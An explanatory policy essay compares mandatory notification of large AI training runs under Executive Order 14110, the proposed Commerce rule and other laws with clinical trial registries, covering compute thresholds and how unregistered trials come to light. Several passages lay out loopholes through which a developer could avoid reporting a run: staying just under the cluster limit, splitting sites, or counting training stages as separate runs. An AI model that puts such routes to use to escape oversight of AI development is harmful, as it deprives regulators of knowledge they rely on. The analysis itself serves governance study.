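# Mandatory notification of large AI training runs compared with clinical trial registries

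## What is a training-run notification, and why compare it with a trial registry?

A training-run notification is a report in which an AI developer tells a public authority that it is training a very large model, or is about to. The developer does not need the authority's permission. The United States adopted such a duty in 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union has its own notification rule, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the largest developers. Supporters of these duties often point to older registers of companies, pesticides or dangerous pathogens. Clinical trial registries are a closer parallel than most, because they list experiments rather than finished products. Researchers who test a treatment on people must register many such trials, often before the first participant joins.

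### Training runs, operations and thresholds

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a network defined by a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that sets those weights. The computer passes examples through the network, measures the errors, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the result, for instance by fine-tuning it on narrower data or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning).

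The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of operations it uses. An operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A compute threshold is the total above which a legal duty applies. The executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25, a tenth as many.

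These numbers mean little until one turns them into machines. Take a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, and assume that the run gets 40% of that peak, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Assume also that each chip draws 1.4 kW, counting its share of the server, the network and the cooling. Then:

- 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days
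- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 90 days ≈ 32,000 chips
- 32,000 chips × 1.4 kW ≈ 45 MW

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has roughly this peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The B200, from the next generation, reaches about 2.25 × 10^15, so about 14,000 of them could finish the same run in 90 days at the same 40% of peak. With the older A100, it would take about 103,000. As chips improve, a run at a fixed threshold in operations needs fewer of them, which matters to anyone hoping to spot a run from outside. On the first set of assumptions, a run at the European threshold needs only about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size of AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run in its count, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. On the same assumptions, that run would need 160,000 chips for 90 days.

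Governments worry about what a model can do, but Heim and Koessler give largely practical reasons for counting the operations used to train it instead. A developer can estimate the total before the run begins, whereas it learns of many capabilities only afterwards. More computation has tended to mean more capability. It also costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms. An outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler call the threshold an initial filter and concede that it is a crude proxy for risk, which becomes less reliable as developers learn to get the same capability from fewer operations.

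Which computation to count is less settled. Heim and Koessler propose counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, both count. The difference was small in 2024, but it is harder to dismiss now that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when people use the model.

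### What a trial registry records

A clinical trial registry is a database of studies on people. An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs, lists the sponsor, the condition, the treatment, the study design, the planned number of participants, who may take part, and the study's locations and dates. It also states the primary outcome, which is the measurement the researchers will use to judge whether the treatment worked, and when they will take it. Each trial has an identifying number that later papers can cite. For many trials, the sponsor must add the results. Anyone can read the entry and its earlier versions to see whether the primary outcome changed. A listing does not mean that the government has approved the study.

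### Public registry, confidential notice, licence

American medicine has separate instruments for telling the public, telling the regulator and getting permission, and people who discuss "registering" AI tend to conflate them. ClinicalTrials.gov is the public registry. Before testing a new drug on people, a sponsor must also send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application, with animal study results, manufacturing details and the trial plan. This notice is confidential, and the FDA will not normally confirm that it exists unless the sponsor has already made it public. The sponsor may begin the trial after 30 days unless the FDA objects, and the FDA can stop it later by ordering a clinical hold. Selling the drug requires a licence, so if the FDA does not answer, the company may not sell it.

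Notification of training runs can take any of these forms. The executive order and the EU rule are closest to a confidential notice, though without the 30-day wait. A public version has also had supporters, and an early draft of the AI Act would have put the details of large models in a public database. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) contrasts its own proposal with that database. Under the proposal, developers would confidentially tell the government a model's size, its training methods and data, and its known capabilities. They would not have to meet any standard, but it would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) adds that the government could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration. Although it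 is called a registry, this looks more like the investigational new drug application than ClinicalTrials.gov, because the filing is confidential, developers have no test to pass, and the government can still stop them.

A notification requirement can also lead to a licensing requirement. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how this could happen in stages. Companies first notify the government of a planned run, later they submit a risk assessment with the notice, and eventually the regulator might have to approve the run, as regulators already do for some high-risk biological experiments and for rocket launches. Congress has a licensing bill before it, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, but the bill covers the release of models and not their training. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a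 full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model.

It also matters what a register lists and when entries are made. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register models before public deployment, by which time the training run is over. Registration in China's register of algorithms comes later still, with a deadline of ten days after publication, according to the research group Convergence Analysis. New York lists companies instead. The state opened a portal in November 2026 where large developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The medical counterpart would be a list of hospitals that do research, which is useful but does not identify individual trials. To do for AI what prospective registration does for trials,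 a register would have to list training runs, with each entry made before the run starts.

### Why a duty to declare might expose what nobody declared

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly think registration would help because it would separate scrupulous developers from the rest. They expect most of those who comply to mean no harm, and they accept that a developer with something to hide will not register.

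One argument for mandatory notification is roughly that, without a duty to report, a government can learn nothing from a developer's silence. Plenty of firms keep quiet for ordinary commercial reasons, and a government that discovers a large secret project has no grounds for complaint. With the duty in place, failing to report a run above the threshold is an offence. An investigator who finds an unreported run has to show only that it was large, not that the model is dangerous. Investigators also have fewer places to look, because the honest developers are already on the list.

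The sorting is less clear in practice because, as Heim and Koessler note, there is no standard method for measuring a run's operations, so a missing entry near the threshold may reflect a different way of counting. A bigger difficulty is that the argument assumes someone has already found the run, and a register can reveal a missing run only when compared with some other record. Medicine has such records, because a trial whose sponsor wants publication or a marketing licence eventually leaves a trace with a journal or a regulator, and either can turn away an unregistered trial. Hadfield and colleagues want customers to provide a similar check for AI by asking for evidence of registration before they buy. This could work well for a model on sale, but it does much less about a model that a developer keeps for its own use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out such internal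 systems as the ones outsiders know least about.

Anyone can compare ClinicalTrials.gov with the published literature, and researchers regularly do, but only the regulator can make that comparison when notices are confidential. Hadfield defends confidentiality by arguing that the purpose is to inform the government about the industry, and that transparency to the public is a separate matter. That is a fair defence if the aim is to build the government's knowledge. But if the aim is to catch omissions, confidentiality excludes the outsiders who could check most cheaply.

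### Two meanings of "undisclosed", and the problem of completeness

People who worry about undisclosed frontier development (work on the most capable models of the day) may be worried about unreported runs, which a rule required someone to report and nobody did. They may instead be worried about unannounced development, which is frontier work that the public does not know about, whether or not a rule required a report.

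Whether a company has reported a training run to the regulator is separate from whether it has announced the run publicly. Suppose a rule requires notice of runs above 10^26 operations. A company that uses 2 × 10^26 and files nothing has an unreported run, even if its chief executive talks about it in interviews. If the company files on time, in confidence, and tells nobody else, the run is unannounced but the regulator knows about it. A company that stops at 8 × 10^25 owes no notice and can keep the whole project secret without breaking the rule.

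Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this count includes post-training. The public knows about these models because Anthropic released them. If the company had not released one of them, a rule with a threshold of 10^26 would not have produced an entry for it, even with perfect enforcement. A threshold of 10^25 might have covered it, depending on the size of the run.

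Unreported runs reduce a register's completeness, which is the proportion of reportable runs that it contains. Accuracy is whether the entries are true. If developers carry out ten runs above the threshold and report nine of them faithfully, every entry is accurate and the register is 90% complete. Hadfield's proposed penalties for fraudulent or incomplete disclosures address accuracy, because they apply only when a developer has disclosed something. A regulator can test accuracy by asking for the records behind an entry. It cannot calculate completeness from the register alone, because the total number of reportable runs includes those missing from the register. To do that, it needs to check the register against a record made by someone other than the developer, such as a cloud provider's accounts.

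A high percentage of completeness is also less reassuring when the numbers are small. Trial registries hold many thousands of studies, and 90% completeness would be impressive. Belfield estimated in 2024 that frontier regulation could concentrate on five to ten companies, and that a company capable of a frontier run would make one or two a year, which gives between five and twenty runs annually. With so few runs, the regulator can hope to know every developer by name, which is an advantage over medicine. But if one run in ten is missing, it could be the one that produced the year's most capable model, and its developer may have had the strongest reason to leave it out. The question is therefore whether a duty to notify can reveal frontier development that nobody reported and, if it cannot do so alone, what other records a government would need to compare with the register.

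## How do trial registries expose unregistered experiments, and how often do they miss them?

Medicine has had public trial registers for more than twenty years, and journal editors, regulators and academics check them against other records. These checks have exposed thousands of late and missing entries. They are much less effective at catching researchers who leave no other record of their trials, partly because the people who campaigned for the registers were worried about a different problem.

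### Why medicine built registers, and what the rules require

Trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. Suppose twenty teams test a drug that does nothing. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one of them will see an effect by chance. If only that team publishes, a doctor who searches the journals will find a single trial, which suggests that the drug works. A registry that listed all twenty trials before anyone knew the results would show the doctor that nineteen were missing. If it also recorded what each team planned to measure, the doctor could tell when a team had measured pain, sleep and mood but reported only whichever improved.

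Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective registration and reporting of trial number in randomised clinical trials*, trace the case for a trial registry to a 1986 paper by Simes. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guidance on reporting randomised trials (those that assign treatments by chance), still justifies registration by pointing to unpublished trials and selectively reported outcomes. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, add that registration reduces duplicated research and tells patients which trials are under way. Neither the CONSORT guidance nor the BMJ analysis mentions catching people who experiment in secret.

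Registration stayed largely voluntary until September 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The policy covers trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005, *Is this clinical trial fully registered?*). The editors had no legal power and could only reject the paper, but rejection matters a good deal to an academic whose career depends on publishing.

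In the United States, the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to register some trials of drugs and medical devices. They have until 21 days after the first participant enrols, a looser deadline than the editors'. They must also post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) describes a decade of confusion about which trials the Act covered. A regulation called the Final Rule settled this from January 2017 and provided for fines of more than $10,000 a day.

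The Act does not cover most of the studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, which held more than 500,000 by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The exempt studies include many foreign trials and phase 1 drug trials, which are usually the first to test a new drug in people. The sponsor of a phase 1 trial may still have to send the FDA a confidential application, but the Act does not require a public entry. In October 2020, thirty UK universities had 1,468 trials on the site that had finished more than a year earlier and had no results there. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counts only four of them as breaches of US law, though a court ruling that year extended the duty to report results to older trials and probably raised the number.

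The Declaration of Helsinki is the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for research on people. Since its 2008 revision, it has called for trials to be registered before the first participant joins. It carries no fines, and compliance depends on doctors and the ethics committees that review their plans.

### How an unregistered trial comes to light

The process has four steps:

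1. A rule obliges researchers to register before they enrol anyone, so a missing entry is itself a breach.
2. The registry publishes a dated entry with a unique number.
3. Someone whose cooperation the researchers will need later asks for the number. This is usually a journal editor, though for a new drug it may be the regulator that licenses it.
4. Outsiders compare the register with other records and look for trials that appear in only one of them.

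A trial registration number makes it much easier to check published results against the registry. If a paper quotes the number, a reader can go straight to the trial's entry, as van de Wetering, Scholten and colleagues (2012) explain in *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications*. Otherwise, the reader has to search by title, treatment and author.

Investigators can start from the register to find trials whose results were never published, or start from papers to find published trials that nobody registered. Neither search will find a trial that is missing from both places. Finding one requires a record from before the trial began, which the ethics committee usually has because researchers need its approval to start. DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research that followed trials from ethics approval onwards and found that results routinely went unpublished.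 A regulator's files can serve the same purpose for trials that a company submitted in support of a licence.

A researcher who doesn't register a trial breaks the rules even if they never seek a committee's approval, publish the results or try to sell the treatment. But in that case no editor will ask for a registration number, and there is no paper or approval to compare with the register. The trial will probably come to light only if a participant or a colleague talks about it. The same gap exists for AI models that developers keep for their own use.

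### How often researchers register late, or not at all

Al-Durra and colleagues used software to search 10,500 reports of randomised trials, published in 2,105 journals in 2018, for registration numbers. They found a valid number in 71.2% of the papers. Of the 7,218 registered trials with usable dates, 41.7% had been registered before enrolment began. Together, these figures mean that the team could show that the trial was registered before the first participant joined for fewer than a third of the papers.

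Some of the papers without a registration number describe registered trials, because authors sometimes register a trial and then fail to quote the number. The number was missing from 3,027 papers, too many for the team to search by hand, so Al-Durra and colleagues give no rate of non-registration. They do cite an earlier study in which 16% of the trials without a number in the paper had a registry entry. If the same share held here, about 2,500 of the 10,500 papers, or 24%, would describe unregistered trials. This is a rough estimate that depends on a single earlier study, and it leaves out every trial that never reached a journal.

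Some of the lateness looks innocent, since about a fifth of the late trials missed the deadline by three weeks or less, a delay that US rules allow. Al-Durra and colleagues are more suspicious of trials registered shortly before a paper was submitted. Of the 723 trials registered within a year of submission, 85.2% were late. They call this selective registration bias, meaning that researchers register a trial only once they intend to publish it. Part of this pattern is expected, because few trials go from first participant to finished paper in a year, so almost any trial registered that close to submission would be late. But the worry is reasonable, because if researchers register only when they want to publish, the register will miss the abandoned trials it was meant to record.

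Gatekeeping by journals does make a difference. In ICMJE member journals, 95.5% of papers gave a registration number, compared with 66.0% in journals that did not claim to follow the committee's recommendations. The member journals were less strict about dates, and only 61.3% of their registered trials had been registered on time. Al-Durra and colleagues also cite a survey of editors at journals that claimed to follow the recommendations, in which just 18% compared submissions with the registry entry. This may explain why 109 of the registration numbers they found in papers matched no entry in any registry.

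The EU Clinical Trials Register had the best record, with 81 of 87 trials registered on time. A national regulator has to finish and authorise each entry there. But nearly all of the 2,086 European trials in the sample were in other registers. One team had registered elsewhere after the EU register declined its trial.

Blanco and colleagues studied what happens when a journal does check, using submissions to *The BMJ*, whose editors flag trials that seem to lack timely registration. Among trials submitted from 2019 to 2021, they confirmed registration problems in 176. Researchers had registered 146 of these late, by a median of 193 days, and seven in a register that the ICMJE does not accept. They had not registered the other 23. Journals later published 155 of the 176, including 96 in journals that claimed to follow the same ICMJE rule. Only about one in six of the published papers explicitly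 admitted the problem. A strict editor can do little more than send authors elsewhere unless other editors are equally strict.

Editors also could not rely on authors' answers. *The BMJ* asks on submission whether the trial was prospectively registered. Of the 72 authors who answered this question about a late-registered trial, 60 wrongly said yes. Blanco and colleagues took each trial's start date from the manuscript instead of the registry, because researchers sometimes later change the registry date to make a late entry look timely.

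Trials seem to be registered on time more often than they used to be, though estimates vary widely with the sample. Blanco and colleagues cite a review in which the share registered on time rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013, and later studies that found 58.6% in rheumatology and 69% in Switzerland. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 64% of 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017 were registered on time. *Clinical trial registration was associated with lower risk of bias* found that researchers had registered only 31% of the trials included in a sample of systematic reviews, or 38% of those since 2010, so many trials that doctors rely on are still missing from the registers.

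### Missing results and unused penalties

Once a trial is in a public register, outsiders can easily see that its results are missing. DeVito and colleagues downloaded all of ClinicalTrials.gov and wrote software that identified 4,209 trials whose results were due under the Final Rule as of 16 September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 of them on time (40.9%) and for 2,686 on time or late (63.8%). Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and the US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its trials on time. The same Oxford group set up a website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor. The site, now the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, was still receiving new data in November 2026.

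The 40.9% figure doesn't show how many trials went unregistered, because DeVito and colleagues counted only trials that already had an entry. The registry also withholds one field about a product's regulatory status, so they had to leave out any registered trial whose legal duty depended on it.

The most recent figures come from the FDA, which wrote on 30 March 2026 to more than 2,200 sponsors and investigators about over 3,000 trials whose results appeared to be missing or stuck in quality control, as Wicks and Clissold (2026) report in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. The agency found no results for 29.6% of the trials it analysed, compared with 36.2% in the Oxford study. The lower figure may reflect progress, but the FDA did not say which years it had examined, as King & Spalding note in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*.

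FDA Commissioner Martin Makary suggested that some sponsors were hiding bad results. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold think that missed deadlines, staff turnover and defunct sponsors explain most of the failures. The government's poor record gives their view some support, since a public agency has less commercial reason to hide a result.

Sponsors that break the rules have faced little risk of a penalty. The FDA first sends a pre-notice asking the sponsor to correct the problem. If that fails, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and after another 30 days it can seek a fine. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no fines. By April 2026, according to Wicks and Clissold, the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. It has published the pre-notices since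 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned it, but it refused the group's request for fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In October 2026 the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

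The FDA publishes a table of its formal notices on its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page. In July 2026 the column for fines was empty. The FDA can also issue a notice for failing to register a trial, but all eight trials in the table have a registration number, so each had been registered by the time the agency listed it. The table therefore shows no clear case of the FDA discovering an unregistered trial.

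### He Jiankui and the gene-edited twins

In the best-known case of a trial registry exposing a secret experiment, He Jiankui, a biologist in Shenzhen, China, edited human embryos to disable the CCR5 gene, hoping to produce children resistant to HIV. Chinese ministerial guidance from 2003 prohibited using such embryos to start a pregnancy.

The registry required He to register before recruiting anyone, but he applied long after he had recruited couples and only weeks before the experiment became public, according to Caixin Global's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* (2018). The application gave the start date as 7 March 2017. On 8 November 2018 the registry told He and a colleague that the trial did not meet its requirements. By He's account, the mother gave birth to twin girls early that month. The entry therefore appeared about twenty months after the stated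 start, when the pregnancy was over or almost over.

The application was nevertheless visible online, and a reporter found it. On 25 November, MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) drew on it to describe a team that was recruiting couples, editing embryos with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and transferring them to women. Data attached to the entry showed genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks. The documents did not show whether any of the pregnancies had ended in a birth, and He Jiankui declined to comment. News of the twins came from He himself, whose claim Marchione (2018) reported the next day in *First gene-edited babies claimed in China*.

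The registry helped expose the project, because its entry let a journalist describe the work before He Jiankui had announced it. But he was making little effort to hide it. Shortly before an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong, he had hired a public-relations professional, commissioned an opinion poll and begun talking to ethics advisers. He may well have registered because he hoped to publish, which would fit the pattern of late registration that Al-Durra and colleagues describe. If he had wanted to keep the work secret, he could have left it unregistered.

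The registry's staff had also noticed that something was wrong and asked He's team about the ethics review, consent process, study design and funding, but the team had not answered by 28 November. Caixin Global mentions no warning from the registry to the health authorities in the 17 days between its objection and the news story. The entry may also have been inaccurate, since the university and hospital it named as organisers both denied knowing about the trial.

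The registry was more useful once people knew whom to look for. BioCentury's *Trial registry shows He targeting PCSK9 in human embryos* reported a second embryo-editing trial by He Jiankui, which targeted a different gene and which he had also registered retrospectively.

The World Health Organization responded to the affair by setting up a global registry of human genome-editing research, as Mezher (2019) reported in *WHO Launches Registry for Gene Editing Studies*. However, WHO's *Human Genome Editing (HGE) Registry* takes its data from ordinary trial registries, so a researcher who stays out of those will not appear in it either.

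## What did Executive Order 14110 require, and what replaced it?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made it US policy to require AI companies to report their largest training runs, including planned ones. The Commerce Department sent out a compulsory survey and proposed a permanent reporting rule, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The federal measures that followed rely on voluntary commitments, and the main bill in the House would register companies rather than training runs.

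### The reporting duties in section 4.2

An executive order instructs government departments but does not directly bind private companies. Section 4.2 of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring reports within 90 days and to propose separate rules for cloud providers. It also set reporting thresholds to apply until Commerce chose others.

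| Who reports | What they report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a powerful general-purpose model | Training under way or planned, who owns and holds the weights, how the company protects both, and safety test results | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a large computing cluster | The cluster's existence, location and total computing power | Machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second |
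| US cloud providers with foreign customers | The customer's identity and the existence of the training run | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster that meets the limit above |

The order called the models in the first row "dual-use foundation models". These have at least tens of billions of weights, work across many kinds of task, and perform well at something seriously dangerous, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. A company can't be sure whether a model has such a dangerous ability until it has trained it, so the order covered "potential" dual-use models and relied on the number of operations used in training. The drafting was still awkward, because the duty extended to planned training, but the interim threshold applied to any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which, read literally, excludes a model that is still being planned.

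The safety results were to come from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government's standards institute, NIST, had written guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing events, and on whether the model could copy or spread itself. Because companies only had to share results, a company that had not run such tests had nothing to report.

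The biological threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. On the assumptions used earlier (chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of it), a run of 10^23 operations takes about 32 chips for 90 days, which a university department could manage. It would draw about 45 kW, far too little to stand out on an electricity grid, so the government would depend almost entirely on researchers reporting their own runs.

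The cloud provision was unusual because the report would come from the cloud provider rather than the developer. The provider would name any foreign customer that used its machines for a large training run. It would also have to bar foreign resellers from offering its service unless they passed on the same information about their own customers, and ensure that they verified those customers' identities. The provision relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law for dealing with foreign threats, which explains why it left out American customers. If a US developer rented chips from a US cloud company, there would have been no second report from the provider. The owner of a large enough cluster would have had to declare it to Commerce, but the declaration covered only the machines, not how they were used.

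### A reportable run on an unreportable cluster

The cluster limit was high compared with the training threshold. With the same chips as before, it works out at 100,000 of them, whereas a run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 for 90 days:

- 32,000 chips × 10^15 = 3.2 × 10^19 operations a second, about a third of the limit
- A cluster just under the limit, at 40% of its peak, performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26 in about 29 days
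- In 90 days, the same cluster performs about 3.1 × 10^26 operations

A cluster too small to report could therefore train a model with three times the reportable amount of computation, or about 60% of the amount used in the largest run that Epoch AI lists. The developer would still have had to report the run. But if it didn't, investigators could not have used the government's list of clusters to find it. Lowering the cluster limit to 3 × 10^19 would have made this cluster reportable, though a developer could avoid the lower limit by using half as many chips for twice as long.

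The gap was worse for foreign customers, because the cloud provider had to report only if the run and the cluster both exceeded their thresholds. A foreign company could have rented 32,000 chips in an American data centre and finished a run of 10^26 operations without the provider having to report it. The company would not have had to report the run either under the rule Commerce later proposed, which applied only to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, and individuals in the United States.

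The order also left open how to measure a cluster's theoretical maximum computing speed. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. In 2024 xAI started using a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, which was almost exactly at the limit in 16-bit arithmetic and at double the limit in 8-bit. A company could also divide a run between two sites, since the order counted only machines in a single data centre. Commerce's proposal dropped the single-site condition but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second, so two sites joined by a slower link would still have counted separately.

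### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Biden imposed the duties on developers and cluster owners under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to ensure that American industry could supply the military. Conservative politicians and business groups objected that he was stretching a law about defence production to supervise a largely civilian technology for which Congress had passed no rules. Some of the companies concerned might never sell anything to the armed forces.

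Commerce defended its use of the Act when it published the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The Act lets the President obtain information, require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, and it expressly includes studies of what American industry can do for national defence. Its definition of national defence covers homeland security and some work on critical infrastructure. Commerce argued that because manufacturers already build AI into aircraft, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software, the government needed to know who was developing the most powerful models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could tamper with them. Commerce also argued that the government had to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons.

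Commerce seems to have had the better argument on whether it could collect information. The Act's wording is broad, and the department had already used it to survey other industries about their products, research and supply chains. The objection is stronger against a permanent duty, because a study of an industry normally ends, while the order required information "on an ongoing basis" from any company above the threshold. A test of whether a model can copy itself also has more to do with public safety than with industrial capacity, even if one can construct a military reason for wanting the result. Trump revoked the order before any court had settled the matter.

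The choice of law also limited who could see the reports. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing what companies submit unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence, so only the government could have checked the reports against other records.

### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The survey was compulsory, but the Bureau sent it to companies that it had "identified as developing or planning to develop" the relevant models. This was a reasonable way to question an industry with a handful of leading firms, but a poor way to find developers the Bureau didn't already know about.

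The rule proposed on 11 September 2024 would have put the burden on companies to come forward. It would have worked like this:

1. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company emails the Bureau if it is carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or plans to start one within six months. The same applies to acquiring or building a large cluster.
2. The Bureau sends questions about the training, the weights, the safety tests and any other risks to national security. The company has 30 days to answer.
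3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. It has seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. For the next seven quarters, the company must either report new activity or confirm that it has none.

This is much closer to prospective registration than a list of companies would be, because the company has to identify each planned run. If a developer plans well ahead, the Bureau might hear about a run almost six months before it begins. But notices are due on fixed dates, regardless of when training starts. A company that already had the chips could decide on 16 April to begin a run that day. Its next notice would be due 90 days later, on 15 July, when the run in the example above would be finishing. The rule allowed this, and in any case it did not require the company to wait for the Bureau's reply.

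The proposal was right to require quarterly confirmations, but it applied them too narrowly. A company that had filed once could not hide a later run just by staying silent. It would have to lie to the government in writing, which is riskier than failing to report. But a company that had never filed owed no confirmation, so its silence could mean that it had nothing to report or that it was hiding a run. The Bureau could have asked every large owner or renter of AI chips to confirm each quarter that it had no reportable run. This would have been a small burden because so few companies could afford such a run.

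The proposed rule partly settled how to count operations. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which is most of what a training chip does, counted as two operations. Training included later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the rule was less clear about whether to add the stages together. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed the order's threshold. But the proposed rule applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26, so the company could have argued that it had carried out two smaller runs.

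The proposal left out models trained mainly on biological data, which the Bureau said it would cover in a separate survey. The main rule therefore applied only to large technology companies, and the Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 of them exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It expected the new respondents to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. If there were 15, each would spend about 330 hours, a small burden for a company that can afford tens of thousands of chips.

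The proposed section was weakest on verification. The Bureau could return an incomplete answer, but the section gave it no procedure for checking whether a complete one was true, and set no penalty. The Defense Production Act partly filled the gap. The government could have used the Act's powers to inspect records and take sworn testimony, and the Act makes wilfully refusing to provide required information a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The prison term might worry an executive, but the fine would not worry a company spending about $140 million on a run of 10^26 operations, assuming a chip costs $2 an hour to rent.

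### What the government had learned by January 2025

Commerce collected answers to its survey but must keep them confidential, and the Federal Register notice does not give the number of replies or name any company. Eight months after the compulsory survey, the Bureau published an estimate of "between zero and 15 companies." The range may start at zero because no company had declared anything above the thresholds, or because the Bureau kept it wide to protect what companies had told it.

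The Bureau also wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing an Epoch AI survey of large models from April 2024. So for most of the time the order was in force, few or no finished training runs were large enough to be covered. The government intended this, because it wanted the system in place before the first such model arrived.

The first training run above the threshold probably took place just before the order ended. In early January 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI had finished pre-training Grok 3 with ten times the computation of Grok 2. xAI has not published a total, but Epoch AI estimates several times 10^26 operations, based on what is known about the chips and how long they ran. If that is right, at least one American company crossed the threshold while the order was in force. xAI released the model in February, a month after the revocation. Because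 the survey answers are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether Commerce knew about the run at the time.

Commerce had not finalized the permanent rule by 20 January, so the rule could not preserve the reporting requirement. Revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports, but the Defense Production Act is still law, and the Bureau had cited an older order delegating the President's information-gathering powers to Commerce. If the Bureau's reading of the Act was right, a later administration could send out another compulsory survey without waiting for Congress, though it would still have to know which companies to ask.

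### Voluntary commitments since 2025

The Trump administration has preferred agreements with companies. The voluntary review introduced in June 2026 takes place before a model's release, so the government would normally hear about the model after most of the training was over. A company that declined to take part, or that intended to keep the model for its own use, could train it without telling the government.

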